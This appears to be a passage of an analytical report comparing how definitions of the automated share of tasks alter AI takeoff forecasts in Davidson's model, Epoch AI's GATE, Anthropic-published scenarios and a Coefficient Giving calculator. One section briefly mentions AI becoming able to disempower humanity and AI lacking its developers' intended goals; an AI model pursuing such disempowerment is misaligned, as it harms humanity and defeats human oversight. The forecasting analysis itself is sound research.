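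The three forecasts can't all be right, because the AI will take the same time to learn the remaining tasks however anyone counts them. The analyst mistakenly plots a share weighted by hours on a trend line for the share weighted by wages. If the wage line is right, a line for hours must pass through 60% when the wage line passes through 30%. Both lines then reach 100% together, 7 years later, because AI that can do every task scores 100% with any weights.

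When each definition has its own line, the choice of definition changes when takeoff starts instead of when it ends. Suppose AI learned data entry a year and a half before correspondence. Data entry alone is 20% of tasks by count and 30% by hours, so by those measures takeoff starts with data entry and lasts 8.5 years. It is only 15% by wages, so by that measure takeoff starts with correspondence and lasts 7 years.

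Misreading the share matters more inside a model, because other equations use it. Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the fraction of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit, and the resources going into hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%. Suppose AI did a fifth of the data entry in the five-task economy. This work accounts for 6% of hours but only 3% of wages, so a modeller who entered the share of hours would start the investment boom too early.

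Estimates of today's share affect the forecast too. Davidson discarded simulations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 factors of ten and shortened takeoff from about 5 years to 4. A looser definition of automation would have given a higher share for 2023, and Davidson would have discarded fewer of the simulations with wide gaps.

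### The economy or AI research

Davidson reports separate durations for tasks in the general economy and tasks in software and hardware research:

| Years from 20% to 100% | General economy | Software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Median | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Median if AGI needs far less training compute | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Davidson's own median, after adjustments | 3 | 5 |

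Takeoff takes longer in research than in the economy, even though he expects research to be easier to automate, because the research measurement starts earlier. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may already be able to automate 40% of research, and effective compute is growing faster. The research figure includes the slower years before that point.

His own estimates span a wider range than the simulations. He gives a 10% chance that takeoff in the general economy lasts less than about four months, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years.

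The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the general economy. It weights tasks by output instead of wages, but the extra eight months probably come from other differences between versions of the model.

### Where to start and stop the clock

If the automated share rises in a straight line, takeoff lasts 9.5 years when it starts at 5%, 8 years when it starts at 20%, and 5 years when it starts at 50%. With faster research, the figures are 4.5, 3.2 and 1.3 years.

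A forecaster can avoid choosing a starting percentage by counting back from full automation, though this still requires a definition of 100%. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. He thinks this growth is too fast because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI.

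Setting the endpoint at 95% instead of 100% makes the forecast date only half a year earlier on the straight line, but the last few tasks could be much harder than the rest. If the last five percentage points took an order of magnitude instead of a quarter of one, the date would be two years earlier.

An S-shaped path makes the finish even more important. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for Coefficient Giving, derives one by assuming that the cost of machines falls steadily and that firms automate a task once a machine is cheaper than a person. Most tasks are of middling difficulty, with a few very easy or very hard ones. The time from 5% to 95% is then

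years = 2 × ν × ln(19) / λ

where ν (nu) measures how widely tasks differ in difficulty and λ (lambda) is how fast machine costs fall. If this takes 15 years, going from 95% to 99% takes another 4.2, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 5.9. The curve never reaches 100%. The calculator that accompanies the note cuts off both ends of the curve and stretches the middle, so its 100% corresponds to about 95% on the original curve.

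### What AI could do and what it does

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that AI would take about 3 years to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them, and about 10 years to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%. The second period would presumably be longer if it ended at 100%.

The 10-year figure is based on the assumption that AI has the goals its developers intended. New technologies usually take decades to noticeably affect GDP growth, and workers and companies that AI would replace will try to block it. People may also hesitate to let AI make important decisions, such as how to run a government, even with strong evidence that it is safe.

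Deployment could also happen suddenly. A company that can automate its own research may keep improving its AI instead of selling it, then release a much more capable system once progress slows. Davidson isn't confident about the 10 years, which he based on his own judgement rather than the simulations.

Someone who tracked only deployment might think takeoff hadn't started even when AI was close to being able to disempower humanity. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* puts a 15% chance on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it reaches that point. That amount corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. But Davidson expects AI to be able to perform more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it becomes that dangerous.

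### Copies, partial tasks and new tasks

Requiring enough copies of AI to replace everyone usually changes the forecast by less than a year. Allowing AI extra time to think matters more. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. If long and expensive thinking counts, full automation might need 10 to 1,000 times less training compute. Including this in the model makes his best-guess date about 5 years earlier.

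Partial automation can change the length of takeoff far more. In Davidson's toy model, a low-level task counts only when using AI for it is practical, so the share doesn't pass 20% until AI can do about 88 of the 100 tasks. If AI learns ten tasks a year, going from 20% to 100% takes 1.2 years under this definition, compared with 8 years if each task counts as soon as AI can do it.

The 1.2-year figure depends on the toy model's threshold of 80 out of 90 tasks, which is unsupported. Using this argument to shrink Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would also count the difficulty of partial automation twice, since he already took it into account when he chose the gap.

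New human tasks slow the rise in the automated share if the task list is updated to include them. Korinek and colleagues use a "reinstatement ratio", the number of new human tasks for each task that AI automates. It is one for every four in their middle scenario and one for every two in their modest scenario, which is similar to the American record from 1987 to 2017. In the straight-line illustration, if AI takes over 10 percentage points of the current list a year, new tasks offset 2.5 or 5 of those points, so going from 20% to 100% takes 10.7 or 16 years instead of 8.

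### The choices side by side

| Choice | Effect on the forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Read the share by count or hours on a line drawn for wages | Time left falls from 7 years to 6 or 4 | Calculated |
| Give count and hours their own lines | Takeoff lengthens from 7 years to 8.5 | Calculated |
| Use research tasks instead of the general economy | Median rises from 2.9 years to 4.3 | Published, Davidson |
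| Require enough copies to automate the tasks, not just perform them | Usually changes results by less than a year | Published, Davidson |
| Let AI think for longer | Full automation comes about 5 years sooner | Published, Davidson |
| Measure deployment instead of capability | Takeoff lengthens from about 3 years to 10 | Published judgement, Davidson |
| Start at 5% or 50% instead of 20% | 8 years becomes 9.5 or 5 | Calculated |
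| Stop at 95% instead of 100% | 8 years becomes 7.5, or 6 if the last tasks are hard enough to keep the total at 8 but take two years | Calculated |
| Use a current list instead of a fixed one | 8 years becomes 10.7 or 16 | Calculated, with ratios from Korinek and colleagues |
| Count partial automation only when it is practical | 8 years becomes 1.2 | Calculated from Davidson's toy model |

The calculated rows assume constant speed. Their effects can't be added together, because several of the choices change the same part of the path.

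### The share in Epoch AI's model

*GATE* gives equal weight to all tasks, manual and cognitive. Each task also starts with the same amount of labour, so the share is the same within the model whether it is measured by count, hours or wages. The choice of measure does matter for comparing the model's share with data on real jobs.

Including manual work changes what 100% means. Suppose cognitive work is 62% of all labour and AI can do all of it but no manual work. The automated share would be 100% by Davidson's definition and 62% by *GATE*'s. Davidson's starting point of 20% would be about 12% in *GATE*.

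In *GATE*, the gap runs from a threshold in effective compute to full automation, while Davidson's runs from 20% automation to full automation. *GATE* keeps the share at its initial level until compute reaches the threshold, then raises it by the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 100%. If the initial share is 1% and the gap is four factors of ten, each factor adds almost 25 points, compared with 20 under Davidson's definition. If effective compute grows by half a factor of ten a year, going from 20% to 100% takes 6.5 years instead of 8.

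Epoch AI chooses the initial share so that spending on compute in the model matches actual spending, rather than deriving it from a list of tasks. Entering an exposure score of 15% instead would change the forecast from 6.5 years to 7.5, and the model would no longer match the spending data.

### The share in Anthropic's scenarios

In scenarios published by Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues choose a path for AI up to 2030 and calculate how it would affect the economy. They don't predict how long takeoff lasts. They split the automation share into four parts: the tasks that AI affects, how often people use AI for them, how often AI works without a person, and how many new tasks appear.

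They count 62.4% of work as cognitive. Dividing their figures by 62.4% gives shares of cognitive work that are easier to compare with Davidson's:

| Share of cognitive work in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI affects the task | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| People use AI for the work, or AI does it alone | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| AI does it alone | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| AI does it alone, minus new human tasks | 2% | 11% | 43% |

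In the substantial scenario, AI has passed Davidson's 20% mark by the first measure but not by the other three. The starting figures for mid-2026 also fall on both sides of that mark, since AI affects 22% of cognitive work but people use it for only about 2%. Neither figure measures what Davidson means by "readily automate". The 22% comes from Anthropic's data on observed use of Claude, and the 2% depends partly on how widely people use AI.

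Leaving out one of the parts can greatly change the forecast. In the substantial scenario, an analyst who forgot that people use AI for only 40% of the affected work would calculate a productivity gain of 8.1% instead of 3.2%.

Korinek and colleagues also had to turn people's opinions into a share. They asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a professional. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of them by 2030. The researchers placed the eight tasks on a scale from zero to 95% of cognitive work, so six tasks became about 71%. On this scale, writing routine emails and making a Nobel-level discovery each add about 12 points, though people spend far more time on emails.

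The published sensitivity tests vary economic assumptions instead of the share. In the extreme scenario, the 32% gain in GDP falls to 21% if investors are slow to supply more capital and rises to 43% if they supply as much as firms want at the usual return. The gain ranges from 29% to 37% depending on how quickly cognitive workers' wages adjust.

### The share in Coefficient Giving's calculator

Latham-Proença treats the length of takeoff as an input, with a central value of 15 years and a suggested range of 5 to 30. Redefining the share therefore doesn't change the duration unless the user also changes that input. The 15 years include a few years of rapid change in software and AI research and roughly another decade for factories, power supplies, regulation and reorganisation, so they are much closer to a timeline for deployment than for capability.

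The definition affects the ceiling instead. The share is the fraction of the work people did at the start that machines have effectively automated. It can stop below 100% because machines can't do some tasks, because automation costs too much or the law forbids it, or because customers want a person. Yearly growth at the end of takeoff is 18% with a ceiling of 100%, 12.1% with 75%, and 7.7% with 50%. The 18% comes from a scenario by Korinek and Suh, and the other figures come from the formula

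growth + 5% = 7% × (23% / 7%)^share

where 5% is the yearly depreciation of capital, and 7% and 23% are growth plus depreciation before takeoff and after full automation. For the five-task economy's AI, the formula gives yearly growth of 5.0% with the wage share, 6.3% with the share by count, and 9.3% with the hours share.

Latham-Proença built the calculator to estimate the harm if poorer countries receive AI's boost to growth ten years late. It measures harm in CG$, a unit in which raising one person's income by 1% for one year is worth about CG$500. The central estimate over 25 years is CG$6.14 quadrillion. Halving the ceiling on automation lowers it to CG$2.28 quadrillion, and doubling the length of takeoff lowers it to CG$2.43 quadrillion. The estimate therefore depends about as much on which work can count as automated as on whether takeoff lasts 15 years or 30.

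### Definitions and the compute gap

Davidson considers gaps of about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. If half an order of magnitude were crossed each year, takeoff would last 2 to 16 years, a wider range than most of the definitional choices produce. He ranks the gap second among the inputs that affect the length of takeoff, after the compute needed to train AGI.

The gap depends on the definition, however, because it is the distance between automating 20% and 100% of a particular list of tasks. Two other inputs in his top seven also depend on the list: how much easier research is to automate than other work, and how much research is slowed by the tasks AI can't do.

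In his published simulations, the choice of tasks affects the length of takeoff slightly more than a very large change in the input he ranks first, the compute needed for AGI. Switching from the general economy to research tasks lengthens the median takeoff by 1.4 years. Lowering the median estimate of that compute by a factor of 100,000 shortens takeoff in the general economy by 1.2 years.

The evidence for the gap is also much less precise than the definition. Davidson considers how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2, how much more compute AI needs for some benchmarks than for others, and how IQ varies with brain size. None of this evidence weights tasks by pay, so it supports a gap of four factors of ten about equally well whether the 20% is measured by wages or hours. If AI passed 20% by hours one factor of ten earlier than by wages, takeoff measured by hours should last 10 years instead of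 8, but the evidence is too rough to show whether the two measures differ by that much.
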